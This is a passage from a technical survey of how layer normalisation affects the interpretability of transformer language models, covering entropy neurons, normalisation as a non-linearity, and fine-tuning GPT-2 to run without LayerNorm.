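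On 25,600 tokens of web text, Stolfo and colleagues compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small with 100 neurons picked at random from the 3,072 in the same layer. For the random neurons, the full and frozen-scale effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, the full effect was much larger, and in some cases the frozen-scale effect was only a small fraction of it. The small frozen-scale effect is unsurprising, since these neurons were picked for their weak influence on the logits. The experiment also shows that the neurons do affect the loss, and that most of this effect disappears when the scale is frozen.

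The result for the random neurons also supports freezing the scale. When a typical last-layer neuron in GPT-2 small is ablated alone, freezing the scale makes little difference. The error is concentrated in a few neurons, which researchers can identify by their LogitVar and output-weight size before running the model.

### The effective null space of the unembedding

A vector with large entries can have almost no effect on any logit in GPT-2 small, even though the unembedding matrix is large enough to respond to every direction in the stream. Stolfo and colleagues examined the matrix with a singular value decomposition, which splits the stream into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, measuring how strongly the matrix responds to it. The singular values drop sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th of the 768. The last dozen or so directions therefore hardly affect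 the logits, and Stolfo and colleagues call them an effective null space. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions, which still count in full towards the length of the stream, and so towards the scale.

The paper measures this with $\rho$, the length of the part of a neuron's output weight vector in the effective null space, divided by the length of the full vector. With 12 null directions out of 768, a neuron pointing in a random direction would have a $\rho$ of about 0.125. The neurons with the highest $\rho$ were also those whose effect depended most on the scale. This strengthens the case, because $\rho$ is calculated from the weights alone, while the dependence on the scale was measured with ablations.

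It is less clear why training leaves these directions unread. Stolfo and colleagues suspect dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training and so encourages redundant storage of information. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M (from a family of open research models) that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout. The version with dropout had lower singular values overall, and the gap was widest for roughly the ten smallest. The comparison covers one pair of small models, and the paper does not rule out entropy neurons in models trained without dropout.

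### How large the effect is, and in which models

Stolfo and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, the first-generation Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, and found entropy neurons in all of them. LLaMA2 uses RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean, so the mechanism does not depend on LayerNorm's mean subtraction.

The share of the entropy neurons' effect that runs through the scale varies between models. In GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2 it was about 80 per cent, so an ablation with a frozen scale would capture only about a fifth of the effect. The share was 30 to 40 per cent in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, where the same ablation would still capture most of the effect. The paper suggests that differences in architecture and training settings may be responsible but does not test this.

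These models also regulate confidence in ways that don't depend on the scale. The same paper describes "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. They move the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies of the training text, which a very uncertain model tends to predict. They act through the logits themselves, so an analysis with a frozen scale can still detect their effect.

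*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* independently replicates this result. Ablating the top three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium together lowered the entropy of the model's predictions by over 3 per cent but changed the loss by only 0.1 per cent. The same ablation changed neither in a version of the model fine-tuned to run without LayerNorm. The neurons therefore make the model less confident, as the theory requires, but their average effect on ordinary text is modest.

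The neurons may still be useful despite the tiny change in loss. If a model's confidence is already close to its best setting, a small change in either direction barely affects the average loss, because the effects on right and wrong predictions nearly cancel. A researcher who ranks components by how much their removal raises the average loss could easily place a working confidence control near the bottom.

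### What confidence neurons do on particular texts

Stolfo and colleagues looked most closely at neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small. Whenever its activation rose above its average, they set it back to the average and recorded the change in loss on each token. Without the neuron's extra activity, the loss fell slightly on tokens that the model had predicted correctly and rose sharply on some that it had got confidently wrong. In one passage, the model was confident but wrong that "Mes" would continue as "otherapy", and the neuron's activity limited the loss. As in the two-token example, the neuron raises the loss a little when the prediction is right and lowers it by more when the prediction is wrong.

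Neuron 2378 has its strongest effect on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues took 100-token passages and repeated each one, so that induction heads could predict the second half by copying from the first. In the second half, GPT-2 small's loss and entropy both dropped, and the activity of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. When the researchers held neuron 2378's activity at its average from the first half, entropy fell by up to 70 per cent more, meaning the model copied with much greater confidence.

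Natural text rarely repeats 100 tokens exactly, so they also collected 1,000 natural passages in which some sequence of six tokens occurred twice. Holding the neuron at its average still lowered entropy in these passages, but by at most 20 per cent. A different neuron, 2870, was active mainly during the first few tokens of a repetition. This makes sense for text such as "Mr. Smith … Mr.", where the second "Mr." may be followed by a different name.

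They also traced the neuron's activity back to the induction heads. When they forced the strongest of these, a head in layer 5, to attend only to the first token, the activation of neuron 2378 in the repeated half fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation stayed at about 8. The average cannot carry information about which token to copy, so most of the neuron's response must come from a general signal that the text is repeating. The signal seems to travel mostly through later components, including MLP layers 8 to 10 and a head in the last layer, but this part of the path has only been roughly traced.

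If the path is right, it is a circuit in the ordinary sense. An early head detects repetition, later layers pass this on, and a neuron writes into directions that the unembedding barely reads. The final normalisation then turns the longer stream into a less confident prediction. Someone who studied induction in GPT-2 small with the final scale frozen would find the heads that copy the token, but not the mechanism that keeps the model from copying too confidently. (Changes in the scale can also hide the importance of an ablated component, through one form of what researchers call self-repair.)

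Defenders of frozen scales can fairly reply that this circuit affects how sure the model is but rarely which token it ranks first. Stolfo and colleagues agree. When they ablated last-layer neurons in LLaMA2 7B over 4,000 tokens, ablating those that act through the scale changed entropy but rarely the top prediction. Freezing the final scale therefore loses little when comparing two tokens, but more for findings about probabilities, loss or calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy).

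Later work has not settled how far the induction result extends. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) followed up the link with induction heads by studying entropy neurons when the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. *INTRYGUE* (2026), which is about estimating uncertainty when a model answers from retrieved documents, points out that the original tests used only exact repetition, either synthetic or of short fixed-length sequences. Those tests therefore left open whether the same mechanism operates when a model has to reconcile a document with its own knowledge.

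*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested whether these neurons explain why a chat model's confidence differs from its base model's. It selected the ten neurons with the lowest LogitVar from the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights. The base and post-trained models had mostly the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, which shows that the neurons survive post-training. The paper concluded that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because two neurons with identical output weights can still be active on different texts if post-training has changed the layers that feed them.

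### Normalisation as an activation function

Confidence neurons use the scale to make a prediction flatter or sharper, but in principle normalisation could do much more. Neural networks need non-linear steps, because a stack of purely linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer. These steps are usually the activation functions in MLP layers and the softmax in attention, but dividing by a length is also non-linear.

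Winsor (2022), in *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, shows geometrically what normalisation can do when it follows a simple operation such as stretching. For example, a stretch might multiply the horizontal coordinate of each point on a circle of radius 1 by 5. Normalisation then divides each point by its new length. A point with horizontal coordinate 0.5 moves to 0.94, and one at $-0.5$ moves to $-0.94$. Most points end up near one side or the other, so the combined operation works roughly like taking the sign of a number. Winsor gives the example of reducing a temperature to "hot" or "cold".

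The other is folding. If we add 2 to every horizontal coordinate, the opposite points $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ on the circle become $(3, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, and normalising again takes both to $(1, 0)$. The point $(0, 1)$, midway between them, becomes $(2, 1)$ and then $(0.89, 0.45)$. The two extremes now coincide and the middle is separate from them, much as it would be after taking an absolute value. A network could use this to separate both very hot and very cold temperatures from ordinary ones.

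Winsor trained small networks whose only non-linear step was normalisation. One with three neurons per layer learned to separate two interlocking spirals. Another nearly separated the eight regions of a sphere, where neighbouring regions belonged to opposite classes. Winsor also reports that a network of this kind can learn to classify MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. However, these networks needed normalisation to learn the tasks because they had no other non-linearity, whereas a transformer also has activation functions and softmax.

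Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, turned the idea into a theorem. Their simplest illustration is the XOR problem, a classic example of something that no linear model can do. The points $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ belong to one class, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ to the other, and no straight line separates them. The solution takes four steps:

1. Rotate the points by 45 degrees. The first class now has horizontal coordinates 0 and 0, and the second has $-0.707$ and $0.707$.
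2. Keep the horizontal coordinates and set every vertical coordinate to 0.5.
3. Divide each point by its length. The first class lands on $(0, 1)$, and the second on $(-0.816, 0.577)$ and $(0.816, 0.577)$.
4. Read off the vertical coordinate, which is 1 for the first class and 0.577 for the second.

Only the third step is non-linear. The method depends on the bias of 0.5 in the second step. Without it, the first class would be at zero, which has no direction to normalise, and the second would be at opposite ends of a line. An analyst who removed the network's biases before studying its normalisation would conclude that normalisation did nothing useful.

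The general proof repeats this trick. The network puts all the data points on a line. For two points with the same label, it shifts the line so that they are equally far from the centre, raises it, and normalises, which puts both at the same height on a circle. Reading off the height merges them. Each round merges at least one pair, so for $m$ points with two labels the process ends after at most $m - 2$ rounds. Ni and colleagues conclude that a network of linear layers and LayerNorms, with three neurons per layer and enough layers, can reproduce any labelling of any finite set of distinct points. With more than two labels, the construction needs extra steps, but at most $2m$ layers in total.

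The proof assumes that $\epsilon$, the small constant in LayerNorm's denominator, is zero. It also leaves out the learned gain and bias, which is harmless because neighbouring linear layers can supply them. The bigger limitation is that the required depth grows with the number of points. For a network of width three, the result guarantees only that $L$ normalisations can fit every labelling of some set of $L + 2$ points. At that width, 25 normalisations, the number in GPT-2 small, would be guaranteed to fit only 27 points. Ni and colleagues describe the bounds as very loose.

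They also tested whether training can find such solutions, using networks with 256 neurons per layer and a version of CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs) in which every image had a random label. A purely linear classifier reached 18.5 per cent accuracy on its training images, while linear layers with LayerNorm reached 55.9 per cent. On randomly labelled MNIST the gain was much smaller, from 15.4 to 19.4 per cent. Networks with batch normalisation in place of LayerNorm never beat the linear classifier. Batch normalisation is convenient for analysts because it folds easily into linear layers, but this also makes it computationally weaker than LayerNorm, at least in networks with no other non-linearity.

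It is less clear how much that power matters in a transformer. Ni and colleagues found that normalising a vector in separate groups is more non-linear than normalising it whole, and that some networks with grouped normalisation fit all the random labels perfectly. But when they replaced every LayerNorm in a translation transformer with the grouped version, its BLEU score rose only from 35.01 to 35.23. A plausible reason is that the transformer's MLP layers and softmax attention already provide most of the non-linearity it needs.

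### Parity and the small constant

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) gives a case where the small constant determines the result. The task, PARITY, is to determine whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, so changing any single symbol changes the answer. Hahn had proved that in a transformer encoder (one whose positions can attend in both directions), changing one symbol of an input of length $n$ changes the output by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. On long strings, the outputs for "odd" and "even" must therefore be very close.

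Chiang and Cholak first built a transformer by hand, without layer normalisation, that recognises PARITY at every length. Let $k$ be the number of 1s and $n$ the length including one added marker token. For even $n$, its final output is

$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}$$

with $c$ any positive constant. The sign is always right, since $s$ is positive exactly when $k$ is odd, but the size quickly becomes negligible. With $c = 1$ and $n = 10$, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.504, and at $n = 1{,}000$ the probability is indistinguishable from a half for any practical purpose. So normalisation isn't needed to get the answer right. What the model lacks is confidence.

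Layer normalisation can supply it. They add a layer that leaves only the numbers $s$ and $-s$ in the vector and sets the other entries to zero. In a vector with $d$ entries, the standard deviation is then $|s|\sqrt{2/d}$, and dividing by it gives $\pm\sqrt{d/2}$ however small $s$ was. A final multiplication makes the model as confident as desired at any length. (The construction uses post-norm layers with a gain of one and no LayerNorm bias. It cancels the effect of mean subtraction by storing every number together with its negative.)

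This works only if $\epsilon$ is exactly zero. Otherwise the division can magnify a number by at most $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, about 316 times for GPT-2's value of 0.00001. At $n = 1{,}000$, $s$ is about 0.0000015, so the division can raise it to at most about 0.0005. A positive $\epsilon$ makes LayerNorm Lipschitz-continuous, meaning there is a limit to how steeply its output can change, so Hahn's result applies again. *Transformers*, a chapter of lecture notes from a 2024 course at the University of Notre Dame, notes that every implementation its author knew of sets $\epsilon$ above zero. In Chiang and Cholak's experiments, normalisation with a positive $\epsilon$ improved the hand-built model's loss, but the loss still climbed towards that of random guessing as strings got longer.

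Chiang and Cholak also trained transformers with layer normalisation on PARITY in many settings, and none learned it. In their hand-built model, the loss oscillates so rapidly as one weight changes that gradient descent would have great difficulty reaching the right value. They conclude that whether a transformer can recognise a language, whether it can do so confidently, and whether it can learn to are three separate questions. They also doubt that confident recognition is a good guide to expressive power, since it can depend on a minor detail such as $\epsilon$.

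### What normalisation does for attention

Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, come closer to real language models because they trained small transformers and looked for the effects they had predicted. They treat LayerNorm as a projection (the mean subtraction) followed by a scaling. (Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, describe LayerNorm in a similar way.)

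After this projection, every vector that a head attends to is perpendicular to $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. A head can therefore give all positions the same score by learning a query that points in that direction. This helps with finding the most common token in a sequence, which requires averaging over all positions. Brody and colleagues trained a one-layer model with eight-dimensional vectors on this task, with and without the projection. Both versions learned it, but the one without the projection needed three times as many training steps. Since mean subtraction folds exactly into other weights, this result concerns how easily a model learns and is no reason to keep the step separate when analysing a trained model.

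The scaling has a stronger claim to compute something of its own. Suppose a head attends to four positions with vectors $(3, 0)$, $(0, 3)$, $(-3, -3)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$. The last lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. Whatever the query, at least one corner of the triangle gets at least as high a score, so the head can never attend most to the fourth position. Brody and colleagues call such a key "unselectable". If every vector is first scaled to length one, the fourth becomes $(0.71, 0.71)$, and a query of $(1, 1)$ gives it a score of 1.41, against 1 for the next highest. When all the vectors have the same length, none can lie inside the shape formed by the others, so a suitable query can pick out any of them.

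Brody and colleagues leave out LayerNorm's gain and bias, but their conclusion still holds with both included, as long as no entry of the gain is zero. The gain stretches the sphere of normalised vectors and the bias shifts it, but neither puts a point inside the convex hull of the others. A small positive constant $\epsilon$ again weakens the guarantee, because a vector whose entries are nearly equal comes out slightly shorter than the others and could in principle be unselectable. This should hardly matter in a model whose stream has a large variance.

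To see whether unselectable keys occur in practice, Brody and colleagues trained a four-layer model of the GPT-2 type on Wikipedia, with and without scaling. Without scaling, 32 to 51 per cent of the keys in each layer were unselectable; with scaling, none were, and the model reached a lower loss. But these models also had only eight dimensions, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small. Brody and colleagues say that both effects are less evident in larger models. They expect unselectable keys to be rare there, because with more dimensions a vector is less likely to fall inside the shape formed by the others.

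## The view that the model should be changed instead of the analysis

The normalisation scale is hard to analyse because it depends on the input, so one remedy is to use a model with constant scales. The neighbouring weights can then absorb these constants, along with the gain, the bias and the mean subtraction. The attention and MLP layers are still non-linear, but the shortened equations no longer omit any effect of normalisation.

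Removing layer normalisation from the model makes several kinds of analysis exact. An analyst can compare paths through different layers by their weights alone, because there are no longer varying divisors. A neuron that writes only into directions the unembedding ignores has no direct effect on the logits, and direct logit attribution gives the exact direct effect of any component.

In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) proposes that interpretability researchers replace GPT-2 small with a LayerNorm-free version as their standard subject. He argues that nobody yet fully understands any capable language model, so understanding even an unusual one would be a major success, and any findings that carried over to ordinary models would be a bonus.

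### Removing LayerNorm by fine-tuning

When Heimersheim replaced all the scales in GPT-2 small at once, the loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20, and further training did not restore the model. (Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8.) The model recovers only if the scales are replaced a few at a time, with fine-tuning in between.

Each removal makes the same substitution, in which an average $\bar\sigma$ takes the place of the scale:

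$$\gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma(x)} + \beta \quad\longrightarrow\quad \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\bar\sigma} + \beta$$

Heimersheim computed the averages from 16 passages of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. The residual stream has a much larger standard deviation at the first token of a text than elsewhere, so he gave that token its own constant. In some places he did the same for the marker that separates documents. Towards the end of the fine-tuning he dropped these exceptions and used a single constant for every position.

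He also split the normalisation in front of each attention layer into two copies, one feeding the queries and keys and the other feeding the values, because the values were more sensitive to the change. In his best run, he trained the model normally for 200 steps, then replaced the scales in front of the MLP layers, one layer every 20 steps. He began replacing the query-key scales at step 440 and the value scales at step 680, and replaced the final scale at step 1,040. By step 1,160 he had also removed the exceptions for special tokens, and the run ended at step 1,200. A run of about 1,000 steps used roughly 500 million tokens and took two hours on one GPU.

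*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* extended the procedure to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to the 1.5 billion parameters of GPT-2 XL. It kept the removal order (MLP, query-key, value, final) but calculated each average from the current training batch just before freezing it, since the averages drift as the model changes. For GPT-2 small, the 37 removals took place between steps 20 and 104, followed by nearly 200 steps of recovery.

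The larger models also needed an additional term in the training loss. Write $\sigma_{b,s}$ for the standard deviation of the final residual stream at position $s$ of text $b$, and $\hat\sigma$ for its average over the batch, leaving out first tokens and document markers. The extra term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{b,s}\big[(\sigma_{b,s} - \hat\sigma)^2\big]$$

One term in the loss penalises a model for having long vectors at some positions and short ones at others. The more even the lengths are, the closer a constant is to the scale it replaces. An early version of the procedure without this term worked on GPT-2 small but not on the larger models.

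Fine-tuning GPT-2 models to work without layer normalisation was unstable. Gradients sometimes exploded, most often while the value scales were being replaced, and some runs never recovered. GPT-2 Large and XL needed a lot of expensive tuning. But the amount of training was modest, at about 157 million tokens for GPT-2 small and 413 million for XL, which has 12 times as many parameters. The online summary of *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* puts this at 0.3 to 1 per cent of the original training data.

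### What the removal costs

A LayerNorm-free model lacks the original's LayerNorm and has also had extra training. To separate the effects of these two changes, the paper includes a control for each model size, fine-tuned for the same number of steps and at the same learning rates, but with LayerNorm kept and no auxiliary loss. The table gives the mean loss on held-out OpenWebText and on a filtered version of the Pile, a more varied collection of text.

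| GPT-2 model | OpenWebText: original | control | LayerNorm-free | Filtered Pile: original | control | LayerNorm-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

On OpenWebText, the LayerNorm-free models all have a lower loss than the original, but only because they have had more training on that kind of text. Their losses are 0.014 to 0.067 higher than the control's. A gap of 0.067 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens is about 6.5 per cent lower.

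On the filtered Pile, a comparison with the original model exaggerates the harm from removing LayerNorm instead of understating it, because fine-tuning on OpenWebText makes all the models somewhat worse there. GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm is 0.081 worse than the original, but the control, which was fine-tuned with LayerNorm, is already 0.073 worse, so the removal accounts for less than 0.01.

Heimersheim's earlier version of GPT-2 small had similar gaps relative to a matched control, of 0.034 on OpenWebText and 0.050 on the Pile. He estimated from scaling laws that training a model with 93 million parameters instead of 117 million would produce a gap of roughly 0.05. Heimersheim's model scored 29.5 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending for a passage, and the control scored 30.0. That comparison is not very informative, since guessing among the four endings would score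 25.

These gaps from the control are small, but fine-tuning the larger models for longer left them about the same size. The paper concludes that LayerNorm gives a small, lasting benefit.

### GPT-2 XL's failure on rare characters

The filtered Pile leaves out any text with tokens that occur in the Pile but never in OpenWebText, such as tabs and certain control characters. On the unfiltered Pile, the mean loss is 2.44 for the original GPT-2 XL, 2.47 for its control and 130.2 for the LayerNorm-free version.

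Its median loss is 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, so the model works normally on nearly all the text. Three samples out of about 10,000 account for the enormous mean. Two are source code and one is a legal document, and each contains a token or sequence of tokens missing from the fine-tuning data, such as a tab after a line break. The loss on single tokens reached 5 million. Ordinary words later in the same text also had very high losses. In one of the code samples, every word of the comment "The commands in this file are only usable by websockets" had a loss between about 10,000 and 220,000.

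An ordinary GPT-2 cannot fail this badly. GPT-2 XL's residual stream has 1,600 entries, so before the gain and bias, the final LayerNorm gives every vector a length of at most 40, the square root of 1,600. This limits the logits, and therefore the loss, on any text. A constant divisor removes that limit. If an unfamiliar token produces an unusually long vector, the inputs to later layers are also unusually long, and those layers can produce even longer vectors. This is the most likely explanation for the runaway losses, though the paper attributes them only to overconfidence.

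The failure matters little for studying how GPT-2 XL completes English sentences, but it matters more for understanding what LayerNorm is for, because an average over ordinary text hardly shows protection against rare, extreme inputs. GPT-2 Large shows milder signs of the same weakness. Its gap from the control is under 0.01 on the filtered Pile but 0.127 on the unfiltered Pile.

### What changed inside the models

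In the original GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector grows from a length of about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, and ends up nearly ten times longer than the vectors at other positions. In the LayerNorm-free version, its length stays between about 300 and 500 throughout. The auxiliary loss encourages this, but it also happened in runs without that loss.

Other researchers had linked the first token's unusually long vector to its role as an attention sink. The sink rate, here the share of heads that give the first token at least 30 per cent of their attention, fell from 55.3 to 45.3 per cent. The vector's length changed much more than that, so most of these heads can evidently attend to the first token without its vector being unusually long.

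The confidence neurons no longer have any effect, but they are still there, with large output weights that point in the same barely read directions.

The LayerNorm-free GPT-2 Medium was also more confident than the original, with the average entropy of its predictions falling from 2.86 to 2.53. Its calibration got worse. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose to 0.034. The first version of the paper gives the original model's error as 0.0019 with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020, so the figure is almost certainly a misprint for 0.019. With that correction, the error rose by a factor of about 1.8.

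The disabled neurons explain part of the overconfidence in GPT-2 small. Ablating the top three confidence neurons in the control brought its entropy to about 2.785, the same as the LayerNorm-free model's. A difference of 0.06 in loss remained, so removing LayerNorm also took away something else.

In GPT-2 XL the overconfidence nearly disappears. Entropy was 2.396 in the original, 2.381 without LayerNorm and 2.358 in the control, so the control was the most confident. Calibration error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* claims that all the LayerNorm-free models are significantly overconfident, which is too strong for GPT-2 XL.

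### Why the final normalisation is different

In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) suggest why removing the final normalisation might make a model overconfident. In the earlier two-token example, the logits were 12 and 16 and the loss on the leading token was 0.018. Doubling the final residual stream would not change these values in a model with a final normalisation, but without one the logits would become 24 and 32 and the loss would drop to 0.0003. Training can therefore lower the loss on tokens that the model already gets right by scaling up the stream. Kanavalau and colleagues call this "logit chasing", and they observed rapid growth in the logits when they removed the final normalisation from small models during training.

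They prevented it with a penalty similar to the auxiliary loss above, but with a fixed target length. The GPT-2 procedure uses the current batch average as its target, so it penalises uneven lengths but not growth in all of them together. Logit chasing could therefore have contributed to the overconfidence of GPT-2 Medium. No one appears to have checked this, and the weak effect in GPT-2 XL would still need explaining. The April 2026 ICLR slides for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, by Baroni, Khara and colleagues, still list the cause of the overconfidence as an open question.

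Kanavalau and colleagues remove normalisation differently, too. They replace each one with a mixture of the normalised vector and a plain rescaling:

$$g\;\gamma \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)} \;+\; (1 - g)\;c\,\tilde\gamma \odot x$$

The number $g$ starts at 1, which gives ordinary RMSNorm, and falls smoothly to 0 in all layers at once. The constant $c$ is chosen to make the two halves match as closely as possible when the change begins, and $\tilde\gamma$ starts as a copy of the gain. Once $g$ is 0, the expression folds into the next weight matrix.

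One experiment replaced layer normalisation while training models of 1 to 30 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. Replacing every normalisation except the last raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5 per cent. Replacing the last one as well raised it by 0.8 to 1.8 per cent, but training was more fragile, and the results for one model size exclude a run that went badly wrong.

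Folding was mainly meant to increase speed, and it made text generation up to 1.18 times faster. But a model that keeps only its final normalisation could also be useful for interpretability. The only varying divisor would be the final one, which all paths to a given prediction share, so an analyst could fairly compare paths through different layers. Confidence neurons could still work, and the logits would still have a ceiling. However, direct logit attribution would not be exact, because removing a component would still change the final scale.

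### Does a small loss gap mean that LayerNorm does little?

The first version of the GPT-2 paper concluded from its loss figures that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The ICLR version has a new title that limits the claim to small models, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, and its abstract says instead that LayerNorm is "not essential at inference to maintain comparable performance in these models".

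The experiments show only that there are models about as good as GPT-2 whose normalisation scales are constant. They don't show whether GPT-2 itself makes much use of its varying scales, because fine-tuning changes all the weights and can move a function from one part of the model to another. Heimersheim wrote that his result makes it unlikely that freezing the scale hides important behaviour, but added in a footnote that the model "absolutely does not work" with frozen scales until it has been fine-tuned.

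That collapse does not prove that the scales compute anything interesting either. The first token's vector is several times longer than the rest, so an average scale fits it very poorly, and an error of that size in every layer could by itself wreck a model. The modest amount of fine-tuning also supports Heimersheim's view, since a model that had to rebuild an elaborate mechanism would probably need more than 1 per cent of its original training data.

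However, mean loss is a poor way to detect the two functions LayerNorm seems most likely to have. Disabling the confidence neurons barely raises the mean loss. GPT-2 XL's runaway failures affected three texts in 10,000 and would have gone unnoticed if the evaluation had used only the filtered data.

When part of a model is replaced, fine-tuning can shift that part's work to the rest of the network. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) replaced some of the attention heads in a model of about 8,000 parameters with short hand-checkable programs, then fine-tuned the model to behave as before. In one run, the new model's predictions were almost identical to the old ones, yet removing the programs made no difference because the rest of the network had learned to do without them. Somani had to add penalties to the training to make the model depend on the programs. The experiment concerns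 attention heads, not normalisation, but a similar shift could have occurred in a LayerNorm-free GPT-2, and the loss would not reveal it.

The first token's vector shrank to a fraction of its former length, which is direct evidence of reorganisation. This is not a problem for someone studying the LayerNorm-free model in its own right, but it is a reason for care when using that model as a stand-in for the original.

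### Models designed to be easier to analyse

Some researchers go further and choose the whole architecture to suit the analysis. Somani wanted circuits that a solver, a program that checks logical and arithmetical claims, could prove correct for every input in a stated set. He trained a model the size of GPT-2 small whose attention weights and MLP neurons are built from straight-line pieces. He then removed all 25 LayerNorms by fine-tuning, because their square roots and divisions are awkward for solvers.

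Removing LayerNorm raised the loss by only 0.0087, from 3.197 to 3.206. But the removal took 5,000 extra training steps, and the comparison is with the model before those steps, so the extra training may have offset part of the harm. Somani raises the same doubt about a second dataset, on which the model without LayerNorm did better. He also designed an alternative to suit the solver, a piecewise-linear normalisation called BandNorm, but it gave the worst losses of all the variants.

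In return, some proofs became very simple. One circuit chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Suppose the correct mark's logit exceeds the other's by a margin $m$, and let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the unembedding rows of the two marks. Changing each entry of the final residual stream by up to $\epsilon$ can reduce the margin by at most $\epsilon \lVert u_1 - u_2 \rVert_1$, where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The choice therefore stays the same whenever $m$ is larger than this bound. This one-line test would not work with a final LayerNorm, because the change would also alter the scale that LayerNorm divides by.

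Somani verified the circuit on all 1,280 prompts in its set, but only after replacing its attention head with a program and retraining the parts around it. He is clear that the proof applies only to this modified version, not to the original model. On a similar task with brackets, no small circuit was exact, and he had to keep all 144 heads.

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers (2025) are trained with nearly all of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron or head has few connections and a circuit is small enough to draw. They keep normalisation but use RMSNorm, which suits this design because subtracting the mean, as LayerNorm does, would undo much of the sparsity. For example, the reading weights $(1, 0, 0, 1)$ have two connections, but folding in the mean subtraction turns them into $(0.5, -0.5, -0.5, 0.5)$, which has four. Subtracting the mean also makes the stream less sparse.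 LayerNorm turns $(0, 0, 0, 4)$ into $(-0.58, -0.58, -0.58, 1.73)$, while RMSNorm gives $(0, 0, 0, 2)$, so inactive entries stay inactive. RMSNorm's gain also folds into the next layer without creating new connections. The wiring of these models is easier to read, but the shortened equations are still not exact because RMSNorm's scale depends on the input.

Not every model without normalisation layers helps in this way. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaced each normalisation layer with Dynamic Tanh, which applies the S-shaped function $\tanh(\alpha x)$ to every entry separately, and the resulting models matched or outperformed ordinary transformers. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) found that a similar function, based on the error function erf, works better still. These replacements make analysis harder. A frozen LayerNorm divides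 the whole vector by one number, which keeps the contributions of different components in proportion. Dynamic Tanh in effect multiplies each entry by a different number that depends on the input. In a model as wide as GPT-2 small, an analyst would have to freeze 768 numbers at each position instead of one, and the contributions would no longer stay in proportion.

### Newer models

Most work on removing normalisation by fine-tuning has used GPT-2 models. The TinyStories models of Kanavalau and colleagues have RMSNorm and other parts typical of current open-weight models, but the largest has only 30 million parameters. In their ICLR slides, Baroni and colleagues ask whether removal generalises beyond GPT-2 XL "(and Pythia)", which suggests they have tried Pythia too, though the slides include no results for it.

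RMSNorm should not be an obstacle, since its scale can be replaced with an average in the same way. Other recent changes could be obstacles, such as QK normalisation, which Qwen3 uses. It adds scales inside every head, so there are many more to replace. It is also meant to improve stability, and instability is already the main difficulty with GPT-2.

Some architectures may rely more heavily on the scale. In a looped transformer, the residual stream passes through the same block repeatedly. Buehlmaier (2026) finds in *LayerNorm as Implicit Gain Control in Looped Transformers* that LayerNorm inside the loop makes the block less sensitive to changes in its input as the activations grow. A constant divisor would remove this effect, and any growth in one pass could then add to growth in the next.

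## Does holding the normalisation scale fixed misjudge a component?

Removing a component's output from the residual stream usually changes the normalisation scale. A researcher can recompute the scale, which makes the remaining components' outputs grow or shrink, or freeze it, which leaves them unchanged. The two procedures can give very different figures for the removed component's effect, and most of the dispute over leaving out normalisation is about which figure to use.

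In a two-dimensional example, the stream is $(4, 3)$ and each normalised entry is the logit of one token. For simplicity, the normalisation is RMSNorm with no gain and without its constant factor, so it divides a vector by its length, which is 5 here. One component supplied $(2, 0)$, so removing it leaves $(2, 3)$, which has a length of 3.606.

| | First logit | Second logit | First minus second |
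|---|---|---|---|
| Full stream | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| Component removed, scale frozen at 5 | 0.400 | 0.600 | −0.200 |
| Component removed, scale recomputed | 0.555 | 0.832 | −0.277 |

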